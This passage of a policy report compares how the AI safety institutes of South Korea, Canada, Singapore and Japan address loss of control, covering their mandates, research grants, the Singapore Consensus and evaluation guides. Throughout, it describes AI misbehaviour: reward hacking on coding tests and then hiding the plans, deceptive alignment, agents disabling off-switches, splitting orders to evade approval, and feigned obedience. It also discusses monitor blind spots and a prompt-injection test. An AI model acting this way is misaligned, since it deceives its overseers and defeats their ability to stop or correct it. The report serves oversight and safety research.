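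This approach is reasonable because a company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model, or admit that an agent ignored a stop command, if the institute can't fine it. But because the results are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the institute checks for such behaviour at all. Cooperation also works best with companies that want something from the institute. Korean firms want help with exports, but a foreign developer of a more capable model may have little reason to submit it for testing, which the EU AI Office can ultimately require.

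At a conference in May 2026, Kim advised companies to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, a traceable identity and records that people can audit, according to Asia Today's *AI 에이전트, 성능보다 통제가 중요”…보안·신뢰 경쟁 본격화* (2026). He said companies should also be able to cut off an agent that behaves abnormally, and people should take part in each important decision. The newspaper gave the example of a share-trading agent that keeps placing reckless bets. These measures limit an agent's opportunity to do harm, but a kill switch is less reassuring if the agent can disable it, so the tests missing from the institute's published work matter.

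The institute's size limits what it can take on. It opened with eight staff seconded from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, while the British institute already had around 130. The science ministry's draft budget for 2027 allots over 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion to safety and trust, a 224-fold difference, according to ministry figures obtained by a member of parliament (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The safety and trust money is for the whole field, not just the institute.

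South Korea's AI Action Plan for 2026–2028 has 12 strategy areas, from computing infrastructure to defence, and none has safety in its title. Even so, in October 2026 the presidential AI strategy committee proposed faster progress on verification and control while rejecting calls to slow AI development (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*).

### Marks at the four levels

| Level | Mark | Basis |
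|---|---|---|
| Law | Absent | No wording on loss of control in the Act's aims, definitions or article titles, or in the summaries of Article 32 and the decree |
| Founding announcement | Named | "Loss of control" is one of the risks that the institute was to research |
| Work programme | Covered under other words | Evasion of oversight, deception and self-replication as example risks; alignment as a research topic |
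| Published research | Absent | An agent test on data leakage and a study of news coverage; no published test of oversight evasion |

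## Canada's institute, with a general mandate and research on alignment

Canada announced its institute on 12 November 2024, two weeks before South Korea opened one that would research loss of control. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) instead gives disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as its examples of risks, and presents all three as misuse of AI.

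The institute had the much wider general task of improving understanding of the risks of advanced AI systems and developing measures against them. Loss of control fits within that task, but the government didn't ask for work on it. The closest passage in the release is a quotation from Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who leads the International AI Safety Report. He called for "robust safety guarantees" for frontier (the most capable) models.

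### Oversight and alignment in the official texts

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's web page comes closer to loss of control than the announcement does. It lists risks from synthetic content, such as impersonation and fraud, and also "systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (Da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024) quotes the same words a month after the announcement, so the government was using both lists at about the same time. The institute edited the page between April and July 2026 but did not change this sentence.

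An agent that switches off its monitor and a model whose workings nobody can follow both hinder oversight, so the phrase could refer to either. This report still counts the phrase as covering loss of control in different words, because the concern is that a system will obstruct its overseers. The phrase counts towards the work programme because the page describes the institute's continuing work.

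The description of AI risks changed in the notes that prepare ministers for questions in Parliament. In November 2024, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) attributed some risks to "the challenge of aligning increasingly capable systems with human-set objectives". The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), which has a 2026 reference number and covers events up to November 2025, omits that sentence and no longer describes alignment as a source of risk. It keeps disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and bioweapons as examples, and adds that public trust is essential for successful AI adoption. It also reports a C$1 million partnership to fund alignment research.

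No law supplements these texts. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the institute has no regulatory powers and that the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. Bengio had told a parliamentary committee that the act should cover systems that find ways to replicate themselves despite instructions not to, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

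### Two research streams

The institute's office at the industry department oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. Two other organisations run most of the research.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research funding body, runs the first stream, in which academics propose their own projects. It received C$27 million of the institute's initial C$50 million, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, runs the second stream, which serves government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security.

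By late 2025 the institute had started 13 government-directed projects. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says their subjects include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, benchmarks and "exploring the risks with autonomous AI agents". The work on agents could address loss of control, but the description is too short to tell. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs expected the government-directed stream to include classified projects, so the public may never see some of the results.

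As part of the institute's work with the International Network, Canada leads research on synthetic content with Australia, and contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual model evaluations led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Neither activity deals with loss of control.

CIFAR had more freedom. It says its programme must address "both short- and long-term risks of frontier AI systems". Brooks named an early edition of Bengio's international report as the first roadmap for choosing priorities. That report covers loss of control, so an academic could apply for funding to study the subject even though the founding announcement hadn't mentioned it.

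### The first ten Catalyst grants

In June 2025 CIFAR awarded ten Catalyst grants of C$100,000 each. Each grant lasts a year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers. The projects described by Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, fall into four groups:

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | Detecting foreign interference (Taylor, McQuinn); protecting the knowledge graphs behind search and chat systems from false information (Bagheri, Tang, Fung) |
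| Privacy and explicit content | Removing problematic training data from image-generating and similar models (Park) |
| Robustness and safety engineering | Automated attacks on language models (Gidel); safety checks for robotics, coding and driving (Khomh, Ma, Goebel); autonomous chemistry laboratories (Aspuru-Guzik) |
| Control and alignment | Hidden reasons behind models' decisions (Bengio); moral and social reasoning in agents (Hadfield); formal rules for agents (McIlraith); control over coding assistants (Cheung, Guo) |

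Bengio's project looks for the hidden reasons behind a language model's decisions and evaluates how accurate the proposed explanations are. It uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many candidate answers, each with a probability proportional to its score. If two explanations score 3 and 1, the network produces the first three times as often as the second.

If an agent deletes a log file, it may be saving disk space or concealing what it did. In this example, the first explanation scores 3 and the second scores 1. A search for the single best explanation returns only the innocent one. A generative flow network samples explanations in proportion to their scores, so it produces the suspicious one a quarter of the time. That might be enough for a guardrail to pause the agent until a person has reviewed the deletion. Bengio's eventual aim is a guardrail that monitors agents. Scoring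 the explanations is difficult, because a poor scoring rule will give plausible stories higher scores than real causes.

Sheila McIlraith's project turns descriptions of desired behaviour into formal rules that people can read, for example by extracting them from a training manual. A company could then check whether an agent had broken a rule such as "never issue a large refund without a supervisor's approval". Such checks would catch clear violations, but not harmful behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit.

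Gillian Hadfield's project uses debate to assess and improve how AI agents that learn alongside other agents reason about social and moral norms. She argues that human values conflict and that societies have built institutions to reconcile them, so AI agents should learn to work within those institutions. Her project deals with the goals and norms an agent follows, and only indirectly with whether people could stop the agent.

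Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo study software engineers who use AI to write and debug code. They plan to interview practitioners, design interfaces with them and test the results. The project's title, "Maintaining meaningful control", comes closest to the language of loss of control, but the immediate concern is whether engineers understand what the assistant is doing. The case of the coding system that wiped a production database shows why this understanding matters. Better interfaces could also slow the loss of skill that contributes to passive loss of control.

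### The Alignment Project

Canada's most direct contribution to research on loss of control is funding for a British programme. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) pledged C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The government described the project's purpose as keeping advanced systems transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight. The project then had about C$29 million, so Canada's share was roughly 3%. When the institute later announced the first 60 grants, it put the total at £27 million.

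CIFAR reserved the money for Canadian research, according to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025). In February 2026, CIFAR funded four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

Linglong Kong is studying whether developers can correct a deployed model by training it further on a small number of examples. He is interested in behaviours that resist such correction, including deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. If further training only teaches the model to hide the behaviour, developers will need more fundamental safeguards to keep control of it.

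Bei Jiang works on failures too rare for ordinary tests to reveal. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its evaluators can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would fail 300 times a day. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools designed for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use. Their results will still be misleading if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

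Zhijing Jin uses game theory to seek provable guarantees against misaligned behaviour when several agents work together. These guarantees hold only if the real agents satisfy the proofs' assumptions. In a more general project, Yonatan Kahn generates data from simulated physics, so that researchers know the data's true structure and can test whether a model has learned it.

### Later grants and results

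CIFAR's other funding rounds moved away from control. In November 2025 it launched two Solution Networks, one on AI-generated evidence in the courts and one on linguistic inequality, each with C$700,000 over two years (University of Waterloo, *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety*, 2025). Its second Catalyst round invited applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities (CIFAR, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, 2025).

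The eight winners, announced in March 2026, share just over C$1 million. Their subjects include political persuasion, Indigenous governance of AI and the certification of AI for professional work (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). One project with "deceptive alignment" in its title is about chatbots whose artificial empathy makes people trust them too much in health care. It doesn't test whether a model hides its goals from developers.

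By March 2026 CIFAR had awarded about C$4.1 million to 24 projects. The four Catalyst grants on control and alignment and the four Alignment Project grants account for about C$1.06 million of that, roughly a quarter. This count is generous because it includes Kahn's work on learning in general.

In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), CIFAR also lists "the loss of human control and oversight" among the malfunctions that the programme aims to guard against. The programme has funded relevant projects, but the 2025 work that Davidson highlights is on other subjects: a tool against disinformation, safeguards for companion chatbots, and a study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. The institute's first blog post, in July 2026, advised evaluators on what information to share about their tests.

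### New money in 2026

Canada's 2026 AI strategy included C$50 million to expand the institute, which would double its initial budget if all the money is new. The funding is for technical research, model evaluations and monitoring of emerging risks, according to *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, by the law firm Blakes. These purposes are as general as the original mandate.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Canadian ministers spoke more openly about loss of control. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said that concerns about "frontier models slipping out of control" were real but not new, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. The following month, Canada and the United Kingdom promised regular exchanges on frontier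 capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but agreed only to "explore" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

The government made its largest investment in this area outside the institute. Canada is putting C$150 million into Bengio's efforts to build safer AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). That is three times the institute's initial budget. With German funding, the total for Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, could reach C$300 million (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). In December the institute received C$2 million for research on cyber defence, which includes making advanced agents more secure (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently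 needs global safety board*, 2026).

### Global catastrophic risks or public trust

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs, at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, had wanted the institute to have clearer priorities from the start. They argued that it should focus mainly on severe global risks that countries can only address together, such as loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI. They said this would protect Canadians and give Canada a central place in international discussions. They also doubted that Canada would produce the next OpenAI, and saw more promise in smaller systems designed to be safe. The investment in LawZero fits that advice.

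They also wanted research on governance, including who should permit the development of dangerous capabilities and how governments should respond to an AI emergency. The second Catalyst round brought in the social scientists and humanities scholars they had called for, but none of its eight projects addresses either question.

The programme's co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, argued for different priorities in February 2025. Lowey reported that they would address current and emerging harms, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy breaches and bias, before the possible existential risk from AI far more intelligent than humans. Régis argued that people won't adopt AI unless they think it is safe. Papernot called safety "a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI".

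Their argument gives a government focused on economic growth a reason to pay for safety research, but it is a poor guide to which risks matter most. A hospital choosing a chatbot will ask about privacy and accuracy, but it has little reason to ask whether a future model will resist retraining. Public trust may remain high until such a model causes harm. The two positions overlap on agents, because a company that wants to delegate work to an agent needs to know it can stop the agent.

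The co-directors were less restrictive in practice than their opening statement suggested. Four months later, four of their first ten grants dealt with control or alignment. Régis also told the Canadian Press that the worldwide shift from safety to adoption worried her.

### Marks at the four levels

| Level | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Absent | No regulatory powers; the proposed AI law died in January 2025 |
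| Founding announcement | Absent | Disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples; otherwise general wording |
| Work programme | Named | "Loss of human control and oversight" among the CIFAR programme's aims; systems that "hinder human oversight" on the official page |
| Published research | Covered under other words | Published descriptions of funded projects on misaligned agents and resistance to correction; no control-related findings among the highlighted results |

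## Singapore's institute, digital trust and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that was almost two years old and had a different purpose. Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced the centre on 1 June 2022, according to *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA is the government agency that regulates and promotes the country's technology and media sectors.

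The Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), develops what it calls trust technologies, including ways to analyse sensitive data without exposing it, verify digital identities, and check whether digital products are trustworthy, including whether AI is fair. Its S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation started in October 2022, more than a year and a half before the centre became a safety institute. No separate budget for the institute has been found.

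IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). On the same day, ministers in Seoul warned of AI that could evade human oversight. NTU described the centre's purpose more generally, as the safe development and deployment of AI.

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA has overall responsibility, develops baseline policy and represents the institute abroad, while the centre leads research and works with IMDA on testing. A November 2024 agreement with the United Kingdom brings together IMDA, the British technology department and both countries' institutes. Its subjects include research on safer AI systems and tests that cover a product's whole life, as Thian reported in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*.

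### The four areas of work

Digital Trust Centre's *About us* gives four initial areas of interest for the institute. A problem of control could fall within at least three of them. The examples below are illustrations, not projects the centre has announced:

| Area | Where a problem of control could fit |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Testing whether a model edits the script meant to shut it down |
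| Safe model design, development and deployment | Training a model to accept correction; restricting what a deployed agent can reach |
| Content assurance | Hardly anywhere, if this means detecting and labelling AI-generated content |
| Governance and policy | Deciding who may stop an agent and which of its actions need a person's approval |

The centre defines AI safety as making sure that models "function as intended and meet specifications". A model that evades shutdown fails that standard, but so does one that makes ordinary errors, such as mistranslations. In its explanation, the centre concentrates on harmful or inaccurate content and on malfunctions that undermine trust, though it also mentions failures of large companies' models that could affect national security.

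Its research topics are closer to present harms. Three of the six concern AI-generated content: preventing harmful output, telling human work from AI work, and tracing harmful media to its creator. Two are about attacking or testing models, and one is about giving models specialist knowledge. The centre also lists six funded projects, on subjects such as fairness, hallucination and explainability. One studies trust in reinforcement learning, which could bear on control, but the centre lists disinformation and hallucination as the areas where it is relevant to the institute.

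### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus

Singapore is also associated with a much more detailed text on loss of control, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The text, published on 8 May 2025, resulted from a conference on AI safety research that Singapore hosted on 26 April, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

Eight academics planned the Singapore Consensus and wrote the first draft. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, NTU's Luke Ong and two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group sent the draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed, as did people from the Japanese, Korean and French institutes and the EU AI Office.

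The Singaporean authorities were closely involved. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA, and Lam Kwok Yan, the Digital Trust Centre's executive director, is listed as a contributor under the institute's name. But the Consensus isn't part of the institute's remit, and Lam's participation doesn't commit the institute to the research it lists. The contributors gave their views as individuals. They listed questions for researchers everywhere, without assigning any to an institute or setting funding or deadlines. They also left out policy research, as The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* pointed out.

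### Risk assessment, development and control

The Singapore Consensus divides AI safety research into three parts. Together these should provide defence in depth, where a later layer of protection can catch what an earlier one misses.

*Risk assessment* means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes audits, field tests with real users and secure ways to give outside evaluators access to a model. Song and colleagues also want better metrology, the science of measurement, because current tests are often hard to repeat and may not measure what they are meant to.

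*Development* covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Specification itself can go wrong. In a case Song and colleagues cite, an AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. This poses a difficulty for the Digital Trust Centre's definition of safety, since a system can fully meet a badly written specification without doing what its developer intended.

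Song and colleagues consider AI hardest to control when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive. To make systems safer by design, researchers could therefore aim for ones that act less independently, know less about dangerous subjects, or have limited ability.

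In the Singapore Consensus, *control* means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening when necessary, for example with an off-switch or a protocol that replaces a harmful output with a safe one. For systems that might resist, the Singapore Consensus proposes research on containment and on corrigibility, which means designing an agent so that authorised people can change its goals or shut it down. It also suggests using AI that doesn't act on its own to check what agents propose to do, an approach Bengio is pursuing in Canada.

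### The section on loss of control

The Singapore Consensus gives loss of control its own section under risk assessment. It uses the definition from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and includes both active and passive loss of control.

The Singapore Consensus proposes assessing the risk by first looking for the capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control. These are autonomous planning and action, evasion of oversight, persuasion, acquiring money or computing power, cyberattacks, and AI research. The next step is to study how often and why a system uses these capabilities against its developers' wishes. Both steps apply to active loss of control. The definition also includes passive loss of control, but the section offers no way to measure it.

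Song and colleagues follow the International AI Safety Report in describing what current systems can do and how much experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control. They treat this disagreement as a reason to develop better assessment methods.

The most specific proposal is to estimate how likely each control strategy is to succeed, alone and in combination. Suppose a company has three monitors, each of which misses one dangerous action in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same action one time in 1,000. If they share a blind spot, all three may miss the same one in ten, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal this difference. Song and colleagues point to a research programme at MIT that does this kind of calculation for nested oversight, in which less capable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

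An institute that specialises in testing could take on such work without changing its remit.

### The institute's research since then

The institute has chosen to focus its technical work on multilingual and multicultural testing and tests of agents, including a joint test with Korea's institute on data leakage, rather than on loss of control. It says it studies how "agentic behaviours emerge and scale", which could include evasion of oversight, but it doesn't mention that in its summary of the work.

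The institute also studies AI's effects on society, including emotional dependency and cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. This work is close to passive loss of control, for which the Singapore Consensus has no measure. But the institute's stated concern is the public interest and long-term well-being, and it doesn't say that people might become unable to take back decisions they have handed to AI. A study of whether office workers can still do a task after a year of delegating it would address passive loss of control more directly.

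Lam's view of the field may help explain the choice of subjects. In IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, he argues that a model must meet its technical specification and also respect the norms of the society where people use it. Criticism of a monarchy, for example, is ordinary in some countries but offensive in others. He also wants a taxonomy of AI risks, with a rigorous test for each type. He doesn't say whether he would include loss of control, though it would be an obvious entry.

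### IMDA's guidance on agents

IMDA comes closer to addressing loss of control in its advice to companies. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA published the first version in January and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

The framework separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. Under the framework, companies should limit both by giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires and having it follow a fixed procedure where one exists. They should also be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and should run risky tasks, such as executing code, in a closed environment.

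IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the agent following instructions. For example, a company should block access to any tool the agent shouldn't use, because the agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction.

High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, should require human approval. IMDA warns that reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. It therefore advises companies to track how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since a very low rejection rate may mean they approve everything. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

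One of the framework's case studies shows how this works in practice. Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection between systems | Propose a repair that an engineer must approve |
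| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The May version added a section on risks from several agents working together. Pricing agents at rival companies, for instance, might settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude. IMDA also warns that testing each agent separately may not predict how they will behave as a group.

### Loss of control under another name?

The framework partly addresses loss of control. It reduces an agent's opportunity to do harm, which is one of the three conditions for loss of control in the International AI Safety Report. Its list of unauthorised actions also includes going ahead without the human approval the agent was told to seek, which bypasses oversight whatever the cause.

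The Singapore Consensus treats ordinary off-switches separately from the problem of shutting down systems that act to prevent it, which it describes as harder. IMDA's advice on taking agents offline concerns malfunctions, so it belongs with the ordinary off-switches. If an agent tried to edit its shutdown script, a company following the advice might well be safe, because the agent would have no permission to change that file. But this protection would depend on the access controls, and a capable agent might find a way through them.

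In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends that companies attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the system blocks them. This tests the restrictions, but not whether the agent would try to get around them. A company that buys an agent usually can't determine that, because it depends on how another company trained the model. An institute with expertise in testing could try to determine it on behalf of all such buyers.

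### Trust as a reason to adopt AI

Singapore defends this approach by arguing that people and companies will use AI more readily if they have grounds to trust it. IMDA argues that assurance, meaning credible evidence that a system is safe and reliable, helps innovation rather than slowing it. The country's mix of languages makes it a good place to test AI, and Lam adds that other countries regard it as a neutral partner. The Consensus opens with a similar argument, that a trusted ecosystem leaves the most room for innovation and avoids a backlash.

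Such work meets a practical need. Lee Gang, whose company ELGO AI provides AI development services, told IMDA that most providers "just develop and launch", and that perhaps one in ten asks how to evaluate a system properly. Providers like these will gain more from a usable test of everyday failures than from research on corrigibility.

As in Canada, though, a focus on adoption can leave out rare and severe risks. If the institute chooses tests based on what would make companies more confident, it may never check whether a model behaves well only while somebody is watching.

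### Marks at the four levels

The work programme gets its mark because of IMDA, which develops policy for the institute. The Digital Trust Centre's own list of areas and topics would count as "absent".

| Level | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Absent | No law setting out the institute's tasks has been found |
| Founding announcement | Absent | Safe development and deployment of AI as the purpose; four general areas of work |
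| Work programme | Covered under other words | IMDA's guidance on agents that act without required human approval |
| Published research | Absent | Tests on languages and data leakage, as the institute describes them; the Singapore Consensus doesn't count, because its contributors wrote as individuals |

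## Japan's institute, evaluation guides and standards

Japan's institute, the first of the six bodies to take up its role, mainly produces guides that help companies test their own AI systems. It also works on the international standards behind such tests. Its original evaluation guide had no section on control, but in July 2026 the institute added one on observing and controlling AI agents.

### The definition of AI safety and the three roles

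J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), named with the institute's own abbreviation, defines AI safety as a human-centred state with four features:

- **Safety and fairness** reduce the risks that AI poses to society, which may be physical, psychological or economic.
- **Privacy** protection prevents improper use of personal data.
- **Security** measures deal with vulnerabilities and outside attacks.
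- **Transparency** means that people can verify how a system works and get appropriate information about it.

An agent that nobody could stop would breach this definition as soon as it hurt someone or cost them money. But none of the four features concerns the ability to stop a system. Security comes closest, but it covers outsiders tampering with an AI system, not the system resisting its operator.

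The institute has three roles. It supports the government by studying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and developing standards. It acts as the national hub, collecting information from industry and universities and bringing organisations together. It also works with foreign institutes towards an international consensus.

IPA, which houses the institute's secretariat, was long called the Information-technology Promotion Agency and is now called the Innovation Platform Agency. It answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and the ministries and agencies involved cover areas from defence and policing to health and agriculture. A steering committee assesses the institute's projects. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, who is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, chairs the committee,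 according to the Japan AI Safety Institute.

### The eleven perspectives

The institute published its evaluation guide in September 2024 and extended it to systems that handle images in March 2025. The July 2026 revision, J-AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), covers agents. Companies that develop or provide AI systems can use it to check them from eleven perspectives:

| Perspective | What a company should aim for |
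|---|---|
| Harmful output | The system withholds abusive language and information useful for crime or terrorism |
| Misinformation and manipulation | The system gives accurate information and doesn't steer users' decisions |
| Fairness and inclusion | Output is free of harmful bias and easy to understand |
| High-risk and unintended use | No serious harm follows if people use the system for something else |
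| Privacy | Protection matches the sensitivity of the data |
| Security | Tampering doesn't cause leaks, unintended changes or stoppages |
| Explainability | Users can see the grounds for an output |
| Robustness | The system stays stable when input is garbled or hostile |
| Data quality | Data is in good condition and its origin is known |
| Verifiability | Logs and documents allow others to check the system |
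| Observation and control (new) | An agent keeps to its goal, and people can notice and stop it if it doesn't |

Observation means monitoring an agent continuously, for instance to detect work outside its permissions, and control means having a way to stop or correct it. The institute added both because limits built in at the design stage may not cover everything an agent does once it is running. The new perspective has two parts, which cover the agent's autonomous behaviour and its interactions with tools, machines and other agents.

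The guide takes its definition of autonomy from a Japanese industrial standard, under which an autonomous system can change its goals or field of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Read literally, this definition puts every autonomous system beyond human control. The guide's own category of "fully autonomous" agents is milder, since it covers agents for which people have set goals, limits and some form of supervision in advance.

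### Testing a purchasing agent

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to watch its stock and order from suppliers. Orders above ¥1 million need a manager's approval. Automatic buying and selling is one of the guide's examples of a high-risk task, so the company has to take particular care.

Its staff first use the design documents to confirm that the agent can open only the stock database and the ordering system, and that it can't change files without authorisation. They then run the agent in a copy of its working environment and check that the system logs each tool call, flags large orders and detects improper changes to the agent's memory. They also look for gradual drift from the original goal over a long run.

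Then they hide an instruction for the agent to order 10,000 umbrellas in a supplier's email. The system passes if it raises an alarm and a manager can stop the order in time.

This test is useful because it shows whether the off-switch works and whether anyone would know when to use it. The measures resemble those in IMDA's framework for agents, which the Japanese institute recommends for guidance on management.

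However, the agent in this test has no particular reason to avoid the off-switch. In everyday use, approvals might slow it down. It could then split a ¥3 million purchase into four orders of ¥750,000, none of which would trigger the alarm. The drift check might catch this, but only if somebody had thought to look for split orders.

To find out beforehand whether the agent tends to do such things, the company would need to test it in a situation where the approval rule conflicts with its goal, and keep it from recognising the test. None of the guide's example checks does this, though companies can add their own.

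The reasoning text a model writes before it acts could help show why it split the order. The guide includes access to this text among its checks, but notes an argument that companies shouldn't collect or store it, for safety reasons. It suggests encrypting any stored text and decrypting it after something has gone wrong. That would help an investigator but come too late to prevent the purchase.

### "Uncontrollable" in the Japanese text

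The guide names the risk of losing control of an AI system in an appendix on agents, which says that an agent that gets round its filters, permissions and monitoring could become "uncontrollable" (制御不能). The appendix uses the same word for the risk that agents copy themselves until there are too many to control. The guide doesn't use 制御喪失, a literal translation of "loss of control".

The appendix also covers much of the rest of how control could be lost, including goals that don't match human intentions, agents that seize extra privileges, deliberately false answers, and agents that feign obedience to get past safety devices. It also describes passive loss of control, in which agents could take over supervision and decisions from people, whose skills would become obsolete until they could no longer intervene.

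According to the summary of the July 2026 revision, these entries come from a review of 34 documents, from which the institute extracted more than 200 risk descriptions. The guide's bibliography includes the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The institute evidently knows the research on loss of control and has passed a good deal of it on to companies.

The institute has been less successful at turning the risks into tests. Most of the checks for agents concern permissions, logs and human intervention, and no check would detect an agent that only pretends to obey. For passive loss of control, the closest checks are whether users know they are dealing with an AI and whether a person can stop high-risk tasks. A company could pass both even if none of its staff knew how to do the agent's job.

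People who read only English could easily miss the change, because the institute's download page offers the July 2026 version only in Japanese. J-AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) translates the previous version into English, and that version has no section on control.

### Red teaming and the evaluation tool

A companion guide, J-AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), explains how to attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The process has three steps: planning and preparation, planning and conducting the attacks, and reporting the results with a plan for improvements. For the 2025 edition, the institute tried the process on a system that looks up documents before it answers, and published the procedure and the resulting paperwork (J-AISI, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド(第1.10版)の公開*).

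The institute describes red teaming as testing a system's defences from an attacker's point of view. It has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems that red teams can use. This work is relevant to loss of control when an outsider hijacks an agent. It is less useful when the agent works against its operator without outside interference. A red team could adapt its methods to look for that, but it would need scenarios that give the agent an incentive to misbehave, as well as attacks that force it to.

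Many companies lacked the expertise to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released an open-source evaluation tool, with data sets, that companies can use for free or adapt. About ten companies joined a task force the following month to suggest improvements, and the institute planned to develop specific proposals from the 2026 financial year.

The tool came out ten months before the guide's section on controlling agents, so its first version can't have been based on that section, but an update could cover it. Running an agent through hundreds of simulated tasks is tedious to do by hand, and a shared set of shutdown scenarios would save each company from writing its own. However, a public set could end up in models' training data, unlike the private tests planned for the EU AI Office.

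### Standards and certificates

The institute puts a good deal of effort into the ISO committee on AI, which writes international standards. Members of its standards team serve as secretaries for the committee's work in Japan and for two of the committee's working groups. The committee is developing ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for conformity assessment (formal checks that an AI system meets a standard), as well as standards for functional safety and for AI testing, including red teaming. Team members also chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards, JIS Q 42005 and 42006.

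In a related project on joint certification, the institute and outside experts are studying how conformity assessment should work for AI, with human-machine cooperation as the test case. J-AISI describes the goal as "formulating a winning scenario for Japan", so trade is part of the motive. The institute and Kyoto University have also examined whether conformity assessment can serve as evidence that a law is working.

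For loss of control, a certificate's value depends on what the assessor checks. An assessor can confirm that a company has an off-switch, keeps logs and has put somebody in charge of them. It is much harder to certify that a model won't try to disable the off-switch, because its behaviour may vary with the prompt, the tools and each new version. A standard can't require a reliable test for this until researchers have developed one. Once they have, the institute would be well placed to get it into a standard that companies in many countries use.

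### Self-replication, social effects and incidents

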